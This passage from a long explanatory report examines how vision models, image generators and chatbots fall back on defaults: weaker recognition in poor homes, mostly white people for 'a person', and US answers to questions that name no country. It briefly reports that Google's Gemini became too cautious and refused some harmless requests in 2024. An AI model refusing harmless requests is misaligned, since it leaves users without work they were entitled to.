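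*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) found no such drawback. Nguyen's team started with 128 million captioned pictures from the web, about a third of them with English captions. Developers usually clean such collections with a program that scores how well each caption fits its picture. These programs tend to favour English. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that one kept 48% of the English captions, a larger share than for any other language. Nguyen's team translated all the captions into English before scoring them, so many more pictures with captions originally in other languages passed.

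With the same share of pairs kept, translating the captions before selecting pairs raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 percentage points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa. It also raised ImageNet accuracy slightly. Accuracy on both tests fell when the team translated the captions but kept the original selection of pictures, so the gains came from choosing different pictures and captions, not from the English wording.

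Dataset size may explain why the two studies disagree about ImageNet. Nguyen's best English-only set had just 16 million pairs, so models trained on it may have been short of examples of every kind. Pouget's team had a much larger supply of English pairs, and adding foreign ones meant giving up useful English ones.

### Newer and larger models

Later models are more accurate on average, but the gap between richer and poorer homes hasn't reliably narrowed. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a successor to SigLIP trained on a mix of English and other languages. The new model scored 55.2% on Dollar Street, compared with 52.1% for a SigLIP model of the same size. But the developers found very minor benefits or none when they compared results by income, and by region on GeoDE.

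More data of the same kind also has a limited effect. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had the same amount of training but drew on either 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs. For the largest model, the larger collection raised accuracy only from 51.4% to 52.6% on Dollar Street and from 95.1% to 95.2% on GeoDE. The larger collection also reduced differences in error between groups, and accuracy in identifying the country of a Dollar Street picture rose much more, from 40.9% to 46.3%.

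English captions can't be the only cause, because the gap also exists in DINOv3, a Meta model that learns from pictures without captions, though it still needs some labelled examples before it can name objects. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model performed 23% worse for low-income homes than for high-income ones, and about equally well for middle-income and high-income homes. The difference between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, down from more than 17% for the previous version.

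In September 2026, *STAMP* compared a range of models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures and reported that better models gained more accuracy on pictures from higher-income homes than on those from lower-income ones. The sample only included homes with incomes of at least $210 a month, so it left out the poorest households, where Pouget and colleagues had found the lowest accuracy.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that training data also remains uneven, with substantially more pictures from some regions than others. It used captions to trace pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large collections that developers use to train image generators and chatbots.

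GeoDE covers only 40 kinds of object and doesn't sort homes by income, so scores of around 95% on it don't show that the problem is almost solved. A program can recognise common objects from every region and still miss many objects in a region's poorest homes.

### Poor pictures or different objects

Programs may do worse on pictures from poorer homes partly because the pictures themselves are worse. Gustafson and colleagues at Meta found almost no correlation between a picture's resolution and whether programs recognised the object. But resolution is only one part of quality, and dark lighting and partly hidden objects were more common among the errors in low-income homes. Some of these scenes would probably be hard for a program to recognise anywhere.

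To look for other causes, the team had annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object. The annotators marked what was different, choosing from 16 features such as colour, shape, texture and background. The team then calculated an error ratio for each feature:

**error ratio = (share of errors with the feature − share of all pictures with it) ÷ share of all pictures with it**

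A ratio of zero means the feature is no more common among errors than among pictures in general. For CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, texture had the highest ratio in low-income homes, at 1.7. Annotators marked an unusual texture in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

Roofs also varied a lot between rich and poor homes, while pens and phones hardly did. The drop in accuracy was about three times as large for the quarter of categories that varied most with income as for the quarter that varied least. This is good evidence that real differences between objects matter, since a general fault in the photographs should affect pens as well as roofs. The evidence isn't perfectly independent, because the "typical" pictures were mostly ones that another recognition program had labelled correctly with the greatest confidence. What counted as unusual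 therefore depended partly on what such programs already recognised.

Gustafson and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the number of training pictures in a category and a program's accuracy on it, and concluded that imbalance between categories explained little. The training data could still have a coverage gap because, as in the soap example, the number of pictures with a label doesn't show how varied they are. A training set can have thousands of pictures of stoves but hardly any of stoves that burn charcoal.

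A change in training can help even without new pictures from poorer homes. In the team's test, a program trained to rely less on texture recognised 29.3% of the objects in pictures from low-income homes with an unusual texture, compared with 25.2% for the standard version.

### Labels that don't fit the object

Some of the apparent errors come from the test's labels. Dollar Street often names an object by its purpose, so "refrigerator" can mean a clay pot that keeps food cool, and "bed" can mean a straw mat. A program that outputs "pot" or "mat" is marked wrong even though it has described the picture correctly. Because poor households more often use a substitute for the standard object, these labels can make the gap in accuracy between rich and poor homes look larger than it is.

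Estimates vary on how common such labels are. Annotators working for Gustafson's team disputed 18.1% of the labels. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) put the average mismatch at 38% in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, but they used AI models, which can make mistakes, to name the objects and find the mismatches. When Gustafson's team asked people in several countries about the disputed labels, people from the region where the photograph was taken rejected them about as often as people from elsewhere (49% and 47%), so the disputes weren't just due to outsiders' unfamiliarity.

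Nwatu and colleagues tried searching for objects by what they do, replacing "stove", for example, with a description of an object that provides heat for cooking. For each category, they measured what share of the right pictures CLIP found from richer and poorer homes. Describing the purpose narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 with a SigLIP 2 model.

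This suggests that some of the failures are default errors. The models could connect a charcoal fire with cooking, but the word "stove" on its own mostly brought up the standard appliance. However, the descriptions made the searches less accurate overall. When the team asked for an object that cleans dishes, CLIP returned pictures of crockery and cutlery.

When phrases gave both an object's name and its purpose, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", CLIP's similarity scores no longer rose with income. It found considerably more of the right pictures from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones. But someone has to know in advance what the object is for, and a program that has to identify an unknown object in a photograph doesn't have that information.

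## Image generators asked for "a person"

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a *prompt*. "A person" is an **underspecified prompt**, meaning that it leaves out a detail that the right answer depends on. A realistic picture has to show someone of a particular age, sex and skin colour, and this prompt specifies none of them. When a researcher sent prompts like this to two commercial generators in early 2026, an automatic classifier labelled 96% of the people in the pictures as white. One generator produced mostly women and the other mostly men. Generators can usually show other people when asked, so these are mainly default errors. The training pictures and their captions explain much of the gender skew in an older generator, but later stages of the process can also change the default.

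### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, a popular generator that anyone can download, makes a picture in three steps, which Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) describe in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers.
2. Starting from random noise, a neural network repeatedly estimates what to remove so that the noise becomes a picture that fits those numbers.
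3. A decoder turns the result into the finished picture.

The network learned to do this from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pictures and captions from the web. In training, the developers add noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise using the caption. Each request starts from different noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time. If nothing else affected the results, the pictures from many requests for "a person" would show each group about as often as it appears in training pictures with similar captions, much as the sampling methods for blurry faces do.

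Developers usually add *guidance*, which makes pictures fit their prompts more closely. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

**guided prediction = prediction without prompt + strength × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)**

A strength of 1 does not change the prediction the model makes with the prompt. Higher settings tend to produce pictures that are especially typical of the prompt, so the results vary less.

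Users can also replace the empty prompt with a *negative prompt*, a list of things to avoid, such as "ugly". Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, argue that developers who recommend this help erase features that don't fit a narrow idea of beauty. They had social media users rate 1,200 generated pictures, and 86.5% showed people with lighter skin. But the prompts specified a gender and described people's looks, so this figure doesn't measure the default for "a person".

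Training on preferred pictures can have a similar effect. Stable Diffusion had extra training on pictures that a scoring program had rated as attractive. In many newer systems, a language model processes the prompt first and may turn "a botanist" into a long description with details the user never mentioned.

### Four neutral prompts

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri used the default settings, generated 400 pictures per prompt with each system, and kept all 3,200. A face-analysis program then estimated each person's race, sex and age.

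The program classified 95.9% of the people from Gemini and 96.9% of those from GPT as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT's. The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. The two systems had opposite defaults for sex:

| Prompt | Women in Gemini's pictures | Women in GPT's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
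| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The four prompts mean almost the same thing, but changing "a human being" to "someone" raised the share of women in GPT's pictures from under 1% to almost three-quarters. An audit that used only "someone" would have found a female default in GPT.

Balestri also measured skin tone separately from race. Balestri first used bright parts of the background to correct each picture's colours for the lighting, then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The most common colours in the remaining skin were averaged and matched to three standard scales, including the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). About nine in ten of GPT's faces were type I or II. Gemini's were darker, and 71% of its faces for "a person" were type III or IV.

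The classifier labelled nearly all of Gemini's people as white even though many had medium skin tones. Makeup may explain some of this, because Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which darkens the measured colour. The 96% figure therefore depends partly on how broadly the classifier defines "white". The scarcity of dark skin is clearer, since GPT produced no faces of type V or VI, and those types made up at most 6.3% of Gemini's faces for any prompt.

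Balestri could examine only the finished pictures, so the test can't show which stage of either system produced its default. Balestri suggests that Gemini's female default may come from an over-correction for male-dominated training data. That is possible, but the results on race give some reason to doubt it, because a developer who adjusted a generator to show more women would probably have tried to show more than one race as well.

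### Generators from China

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, February 2026) describes a similar test of eight downloadable generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each generator made 1,000 portraits of "a person". On average, a classifier labelled 49% of the faces as white, while the team estimates that about 11% of the world's population is white. In six of the eight generators, more than 80% of the people appeared to be aged 20 to 39.

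Kolors, a Chinese generator, produced more than 80% white faces, as did the Western generators Proteus and SANA. But about 90% of the faces from Hunyuan, which is also Chinese, were Asian. Wei and colleagues conclude that Western and Chinese generators have broadly similar biases, because the two regional averages differed much less than the individual generators within each region did. That comparison overstates the similarity, because averaging a generator that makes mostly white faces with one that makes mostly Asian faces gives a mixture that neither produces.

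Still, the other three Chinese generators made too few Asian faces to match China's population. Writing the prompt in Chinese didn't help, and it raised the share of white faces for three of the four generators. It also cut the share of women in Kolors' pictures from 46.2% to 0.3%, though the Chinese prompt was as gender-neutral as the English one.

One explanation is that developers in both regions draw on many of the same web pictures, which over-represent Western countries. But nobody has publicly audited the Chinese generators' training data in much depth, so the evidence for shared data is indirect. Similar preferences in the two regions could also contribute, since commercial pictures in many countries tend to favour young people. Hunyuan's results show that a generator can have a different racial default, but not whether the difference comes from its training data or from later tuning.

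The default also depends on words that have nothing to do with race. When Wei and colleagues asked for "a disgusted person", the average share of white faces rose from 49% to 81%.

### Captions that leave the majority unnamed

Linguists call a word *marked* if it carries an extra sign of some trait. "Lioness" is marked for sex, while "lion" is the ordinary, unmarked form. People often describe each other in the same way, mentioning that a mechanic is a woman but not that one is a man. In this sense, *markedness* is the habit of naming a trait only when it departs from the assumed norm.

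*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether OpenAI's CLIP scored "a photo of a person" as a closer match than every label that named a race, using the racially balanced FairFace photographs. The "person" label came first for 47.9% of white people, but for 5% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. Against labels for sex, it came first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Against labels for age, it came first for more than half of people in their thirties but fewer than 7% of people over 70.

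A later study, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), compared the labels "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" on three sets of white faces. The plain label was the better match for 51%, 54% and 33% of the faces, respectively, so the strength of the effect depends on the photographs.

Ghosh and Caliskan generated 50 pictures of "a person" with Stable Diffusion, which used a CLIP text encoder to process prompts, and compared them with pictures of people from each continent. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.71 for Europe and 0.68 for North America, but 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. The pictures were only slightly more similar to those of "a man" (0.64) than to those of "a woman" (0.59). The default remained even when the prompt named a region. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" were much closer to pictures of Australians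 (0.77) than to pictures of Papua New Guineans (0.31). Ghosh and Caliskan calculated these scores with CLIP, which has a white default of its own, but they also compared pictures by eye and found that the two methods largely agreed.

If captions name only the minority's traits, they can make the default stronger than the pictures alone would. Suppose a training set has 800 pictures of white people and 200 of Black people. The captions mention race for 5% of the white people and half of the Black people, and the rest just say "a person". The pictures with the plain caption then divide like this:

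**white : Black = 800 × 0.95 : 200 × 0.5 = 760 : 100**

White people make up 80% of all the pictures but 88% of those with the caption "a person". Guidance widens the gap, because it favours pictures that are especially likely to have that caption. In an idealised version with a strength of 2, the share of each group with the plain caption counts twice:

**white : Black = 800 × 0.95² : 200 × 0.5² = 722 : 50**

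Now about 94% of the results would show white people. Real guidance follows this rule only roughly, but the example shows how a generator trained on 200 pictures of Black people could still almost never return a Black person for "a person".

### How much the training data explains

Captions on the web do show this habit, at least for gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined LAION captions for pictures of people in 62 occupations. Of the captions for female mechanics, 68% mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

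They wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. For each occupation, they compared the training pictures with pictures that the generator made from prompts such as "a photo of the face of an engineer":

**exaggeration = distance of generated pictures from 50% women − distance of training pictures from 50% women**

In the paper's illustrative example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated ones, an exaggeration of 15 percentage points. Many of the training captions mention gender, though, and the prompt doesn't. Among the training pictures whose captions also leave gender out, only 10% of the engineers are women, so the exaggeration disappears.

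The actual results for the 62 occupations were less tidy, but the apparent exaggeration shrank as the captions and prompts became more alike:

| Comparison | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Only captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 points |
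| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

When a caption used as a prompt mentioned gender, the generated picture matched the training picture's gender 98% of the time. The generator could therefore show a female engineer when told to, but it usually showed a man when the prompt didn't mention gender. Extra training on attractive pictures doesn't seem to have made this worse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more of this training than version 1.4, which produced the results above, but its exaggeration in the first comparison was slightly lower, at 12.07 points.

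Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) checked a much wider range of words in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used automatic tools to label almost 200 million people in a collection of about 400 million web pictures. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they then compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in Stable Diffusion's pictures. In a straight-line fit, the training share accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in Stable Diffusion's share.

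This is good evidence that the generator learned from the data which words go with women and which with men. It doesn't mean that the data caused 64% of the imbalance, because the line would fit just as well if the generator doubled the gender imbalance for every word. The researchers also couldn't draw a conclusion about race, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

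The imbalance in web pictures seems too mild to explain Balestri's results on its own. About 42% of the people in the collection were men and 35% were women, and the tools couldn't classify the rest. A generator that sampled in those proportions wouldn't make 99% of human beings male, as GPT did, or 94% of people female, as Gemini did. The collection had about four times as many white people as Black people, the next largest group, but more than half had no clear racial label. If those figures are roughly right, white people made up 56% to 80% of those with a label. Google and OpenAI may have used more lopsided data, but captions, guidance and later tuning could also have turned a moderate majority into a nearly universal default.

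### Language models that process the prompt

Text models also have defaults. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) asked two models for stories in English and Swedish, including stories about "someone" or "a person". The models often treated dominant identities as the norm. If a model like this expands a prompt, it can add a trait before the image generator runs.

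In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four image generators that use a language model to process prompts with four that don't. They used 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations, from bare job titles to long descriptions written by a language model. They scored how skewed the pictures were in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 (equal shares of every category) to 1 (the strongest skew). The generators with language models were more skewed at every level of prompt detail, and longer prompts generally increased the skew. Adding one trait to a prompt could also make other traits more uniform. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

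This comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model, because the generators also differed in other ways. A more direct test was to remove the *system prompt*, the instructions that tell the language model how to interpret a request. That made the text representations less gendered but hardly changed the pictures. The average score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA. The instructions therefore explain only a small part of the skew in these two generators, and most of it must come from the language model itself, the image generator or their training data.

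### Gemini's forced variety

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot had the opposite problem. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War got Black and Asian people in uniform, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

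A request for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, but the historical setting makes some depictions much more plausible than others. The tuning apparently led the model to handle it like a request for "a person". This was also an error of applying a default too broadly, but here the default was variety rather than the majority.

A general instruction to be fair can increase skew. When Park and colleagues gave the language model a fixed fairness instruction, the skew score for job titles rose from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA. Their own method has the language model write a new instruction for each prompt. It identifies stereotypes the prompt might trigger, keeps any traits the user specified, and varies the others. This lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746, although SANA's pictures then fitted their prompts slightly less well. The prompts were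 about jobs, so the test doesn't show whether the method would avoid Gemini's historical errors.

### The right answer to "a person"

Raghavan argued that Gemini should usually show a range of people because its users live all over the world. One way to do this would be to sample from the world's population, so that about half of the people are women and most aren't white. But there are no global statistics on race, so Wei and colleagues had to estimate the shares by assigning most countries' entire populations to a single racial group. Sampling this way would also suit some users badly. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 17% of the world's people are Black, so a clinic in Nairobi that asked for a picture of "a person" for a leaflet would usually get somebody who didn't look like its patients.

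A local default would suit the clinic better. Wei and colleagues also compared the Western generators with the populations of the United States and Europe, and some looked much less skewed by race against those populations. The Chinese generators other than Hunyuan still produced too few Asian faces to match China's population. All eight produced too many young people by either standard, so the choice of population matters less for age. But a local default requires the system to know where the user is, and even then a writer in Norway may want to illustrate a story set in Peru.

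Park and colleagues used equal shares as their standard, but say the right distribution is an open question. With the four racial groups that Wei and colleagues used, equal shares would make 25% of the faces white, more than twice white people's share of the world's population.

Each of these standards applies to combinations of traits as well as to single traits. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 17.2% of the people were women and 13.9% were Black. If gender, race and age were unrelated, about 2.3% of the people would have been young Black women, but only 0.6% were.

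The system could also ask the user who the picture should show. This suits the clinic's leaflet, where a wrong guess could make the picture useless, but it would be tiresome for someone who wants a quick sketch of a person walking a dog. It also wouldn't work when other software sends the prompts and nobody is there to answer. For a service with users worldwide, a global default seems the most reasonable choice when the prompt gives no context, because it doesn't require a guess about the user. Any place, period or purpose in the prompt should override it.

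## Chatbots that assume the user lives in the United States

The legal drinking age varies by country, but people who ask about it often don't name one because the country seems obvious to them. A chatbot can ask which country they mean, cover several, or assume one. In a test in 11 languages other than English, chatbots included the US answer in half of their responses, about twice as often as the local answers would justify. They more often added it to a correct local answer than gave it instead. Other tests have found weaker or different defaults, partly because they count different things. The text that models learn from explains some of the pattern, and the later training that turns them into chatbots seems to strengthen it.

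### Forty-four questions without a country

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) describes LocQA, a test of which country a model assumes. The team, mostly at Google Research, wrote 44 short questions about things that vary from place to place, such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the shape of a stop sign. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 places, including 20 for Spanish and one for Japanese. Canada counts twice, once for English and once for French. No question names a country, and the annotators avoided words that would give one away, so the language is the only clue. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

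The team put the questions to 32 models with no other instructions. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified the answers that each response presented as correct. People checked 80 of its judgements and agreed with 92% of them. All 32 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores may not hold for current models.

Counting US answers isn't enough, because some countries have the same answer as the United States. The drinking age in Indonesia is also 21, for example. The team therefore subtracted the share of matches to expect anyway:

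**US bias = share of responses that include the US answer − share of local answers that are the same as the US answer**

For example, one LocQA question asks in French for the emergency number. LocQA has seven French-speaking places (Belgium, Canada, the Democratic Republic of Congo, France, Haiti, Mali and Switzerland), and only Canada uses the US number, 911, so the expected share is one in seven, or 0.14. A response that includes 911 scores 1 − 0.14 = 0.86, and one that doesn't scores 0 − 0.14 = −0.14. A model that picked one of the seven places at random would average zero. The score for French is the average over all 44 questions, and a model's overall score is the average over the 11 languages other than English.

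The models gave US answers 50% of the time when the expected share was 26%, an average bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The formula treats some good answers as biased. Asked a vague question in French, a model might sensibly reply that the number is 112 in France and 911 in Canada. Because that reply contains 911, it scores 0.86, the same as a reply that gives only 911. A low score can also be misleading. The judge found neither a local answer nor the US one in 18% of the chatbots' responses, and models that gave fewer concrete answers tended to score lower. But leaving out the responses with neither answer hardly changed the ranking of the models.

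### Added and overwritten answers

Mor-Lan's team also sorted the responses by how the United States came into them:

| What the response did | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model listed those of South Korea, the US and Japan |
| Chose an answer that is right in the US but in only some of the places that share the language | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gave 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
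| Replaced the local answer with the US one | 6.5% | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution |
| Used the US as a point of comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, a model compared Spanish with English |

The cases in the 6.5% are the clearest examples of false normalisation, because the user gets another country's fact and no sign that a local one exists. Those in the 17.5% are milder, because the Korean user gets the right code along with two that the user didn't request.

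US bias was highest for questions about government and infrastructure (0.30) and lowest for those about law (0.05). But there were only three law questions, and more than half of the local answers to them matched the US answer, so the models had fewer chances to show a bias.

The researchers repeated the test with the place stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", and the models still made some mistakes. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its mistakes that were US answers. The more accurate models made fewer mistakes overall, so they didn't necessarily make more mistakes of this kind, but the pattern suggests that the US default is harder to remove than other errors.

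### Countries that share a language

Spanish alone can't tell a model whether the user lives in Spain or Bolivia. To see which countries the models favoured within a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each country's share of the answers with the share it would have if the model treated every country equally:

**regional score = country's share of the model's answers ÷ country's share of the answers in the dataset**

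A score above 1 means the models favoured the country. In Spanish, they favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

Countries with more speakers of the language tended to score higher, but with diminishing returns. A country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher on average. The number of speakers accounted for 41% of the variation between countries. More speakers probably write more text, which would give a model more examples to learn from, but the study didn't measure the amount of text.

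### Base models and chatbots

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In *post-training*, developers tune the base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. If the US bias came only from pretraining, a base model and the chatbot made from it should show it to about the same degree.

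Mor-Lan's team compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of open models from six families. They first gave each model three solved examples whose answers are the same in every country, such as 2 + 2, so that the base models would also give short answers. In every family, the instruction-tuned version had more US bias than the base version, but it tended to have less bias between countries that share a language.

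Listing several countries' numbers in one answer could explain both the rise in US bias and the fall in regional bias. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a base model tends to give one country's number. An instruction-tuned model more often lists several, which makes smaller countries more likely to be mentioned but often adds the United States too. The models whose lists grew most in post-training also had the largest increases in US bias, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between list growth and the fall in regional bias was weaker, at 0.47, and not statistically significant.

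Some of the increase could come from the formula. In the French example, a model that names one of the seven places at random will include 911 one time in seven, and if it names three, it will include 911 three times in seven. Its score for the question rises from 0 to 0.29, although it has no preference for the United States. The formula can't explain all of the increase, because LocQA has only one country each for Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. In those languages, any additional answer has to come from abroad, and the models often chose the American one.

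Even before instruction tuning, larger models had more US bias than smaller ones, so the pretraining data may also contribute. Post-training could strengthen the default by teaching models to list options, or because many of the people who write and rate the examples live in the United States. The team didn't examine or vary the post-training data, so they couldn't separate these explanations. Still, the results give developers a reason to look beyond web text, because more pages about Indonesia might help a model learn Indonesian facts but wouldn't necessarily stop a chatbot from adding American ones.

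### Whose law applies

A wrong country matters more when the question is about tax or unemployment benefits. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested this with 60 short prompts such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese. They sent the prompts to four models from US developers and three from Chinese ones, with three different instructions. A bilingual annotator then read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each one mainly described. These are some of the results:

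| Instruction | Developers | US rules, English prompt | US rules, Chinese prompt | Chinese rules, English prompt | Chinese rules, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | US | 29.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 42.9% |
| None added | Chinese | 16.1% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 61.7% |
| Give only one answer | US | 69.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 58.8% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 81.1% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 46.1% |

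With no added instruction, most responses to English prompts compared several countries or described general principles. When an added instruction required a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. These percentages show which country a model picks when it has to choose one. They don't measure how often it picks one in ordinary use, because real users rarely give such an instruction.

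These models hardly ever applied US rules to a question in Chinese, which seems to conflict with LocQA's results. This is partly because the studies count answers differently. LocQA counts a response that describes the rules in China, the United States and Japan as containing a US answer, but Wang and Suresh put it in a separate category for responses that cover several countries. The studies also ask different questions, and LocQA's overall score is an average across 11 languages.

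For these legal questions, then, the country a chatbot assumes depends on the language of the question. This suits someone in Shanghai but not a Chinese speaker in Toronto, who may get Chinese rules in Chinese and American ones in English. Most English speakers live outside the United States, so American rules often don't apply to them either. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season that Canadian accountants had to correct AI advice that applied US tax rules.

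The audit paper suggests several reasons why chatbots assume a user lives in a particular country. English web text about income tax may mostly concern American institutions, while Chinese text about taxes may mostly concern China's. People who rate answers in post-training may favour American ones, and companies may add hidden instructions about the user's location. The audit tested finished systems, so it can't show how much each cause contributes.

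### Multiple choice and free writing

The format of a question can hide a default. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. In Indonesia, according to the source the team used, the host should put it aside to open later. The models either chose between two options (open it now or later) or wrote advice in their own words. Two other AI models judged whether the written advice fitted the local custom. These are the shares of answers that did:

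| Model | Multiple choice, no country | Multiple choice, country named | Free writing, no country | Free writing, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 83.7% | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 75.9% | 87.3% | 51.9% | 74.5% |

Naming the country improved answers two to four times as much in free writing as in multiple choice. A model can get half of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and the options hint that the timing of the gift matters. In free writing, the model has to consider timing without that hint.

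When the prompt named no country, the models' written advice fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut this difference to 7 to 9 points. By the test from the opening section, roughly two-thirds of the difference was a default error. The rest may be a coverage gap, or the models may have learned the other countries' customs but failed to use them.

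Arif's team found that a false statement about a country's customs can override knowledge that a model still has. When they named the country but added a false statement, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately, the share of suitable advice fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than when they named no country. The researchers then blocked two of the models, Llama and Gemma, from using the false statement while writing. In the situations that a model had handled correctly when given only the country, this raised the share of suitable answers from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma.

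The test is limited because all the prompts were in English and the customs came from a single website, which describes each country as a whole. But Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of format in a study of gender roles, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks. When asked directly, eight models gave answers broadly similar to those of the people surveyed. When the models wrote scripts and stories about people doing the same tasks, they made the characters male more often than their direct answers implied. Outside the United States, this shift was much larger in local languages such as Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba than in English, so testing only in English would have mostly missed it.

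### Societies that look too similar

Even when a prompt names the country, models may make its customs look too much like everyone else's. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The participants rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in ten situations, and the models estimated each society's average rating.

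The models' estimates varied only 43% to 49% as much between societies as the real averages did, depending on the model. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical situation, the correlation between the estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours than in ordinary talking.

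The weak correlation is the more serious problem. When little is known about a society, the best guess is close to the world average, much as the best guess for an unmarked person in the example of a hundred people was close to the majority's value. With a correlation of 0.3, the estimates with the smallest squared error would vary only 0.3 times as much as the true values, and the models' estimates already varied more than that. Spreading them out to match the true range would therefore make the errors larger unless the models also learned which societies differ from the average.

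Asking in the local language helped a little. In a smaller test with 16 societies, it removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, but the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. No model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

Most of the survey participants were students, which could have distorted the comparison. But the students' averages were almost identical to the whole sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy.

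### Tests that find another default, or none

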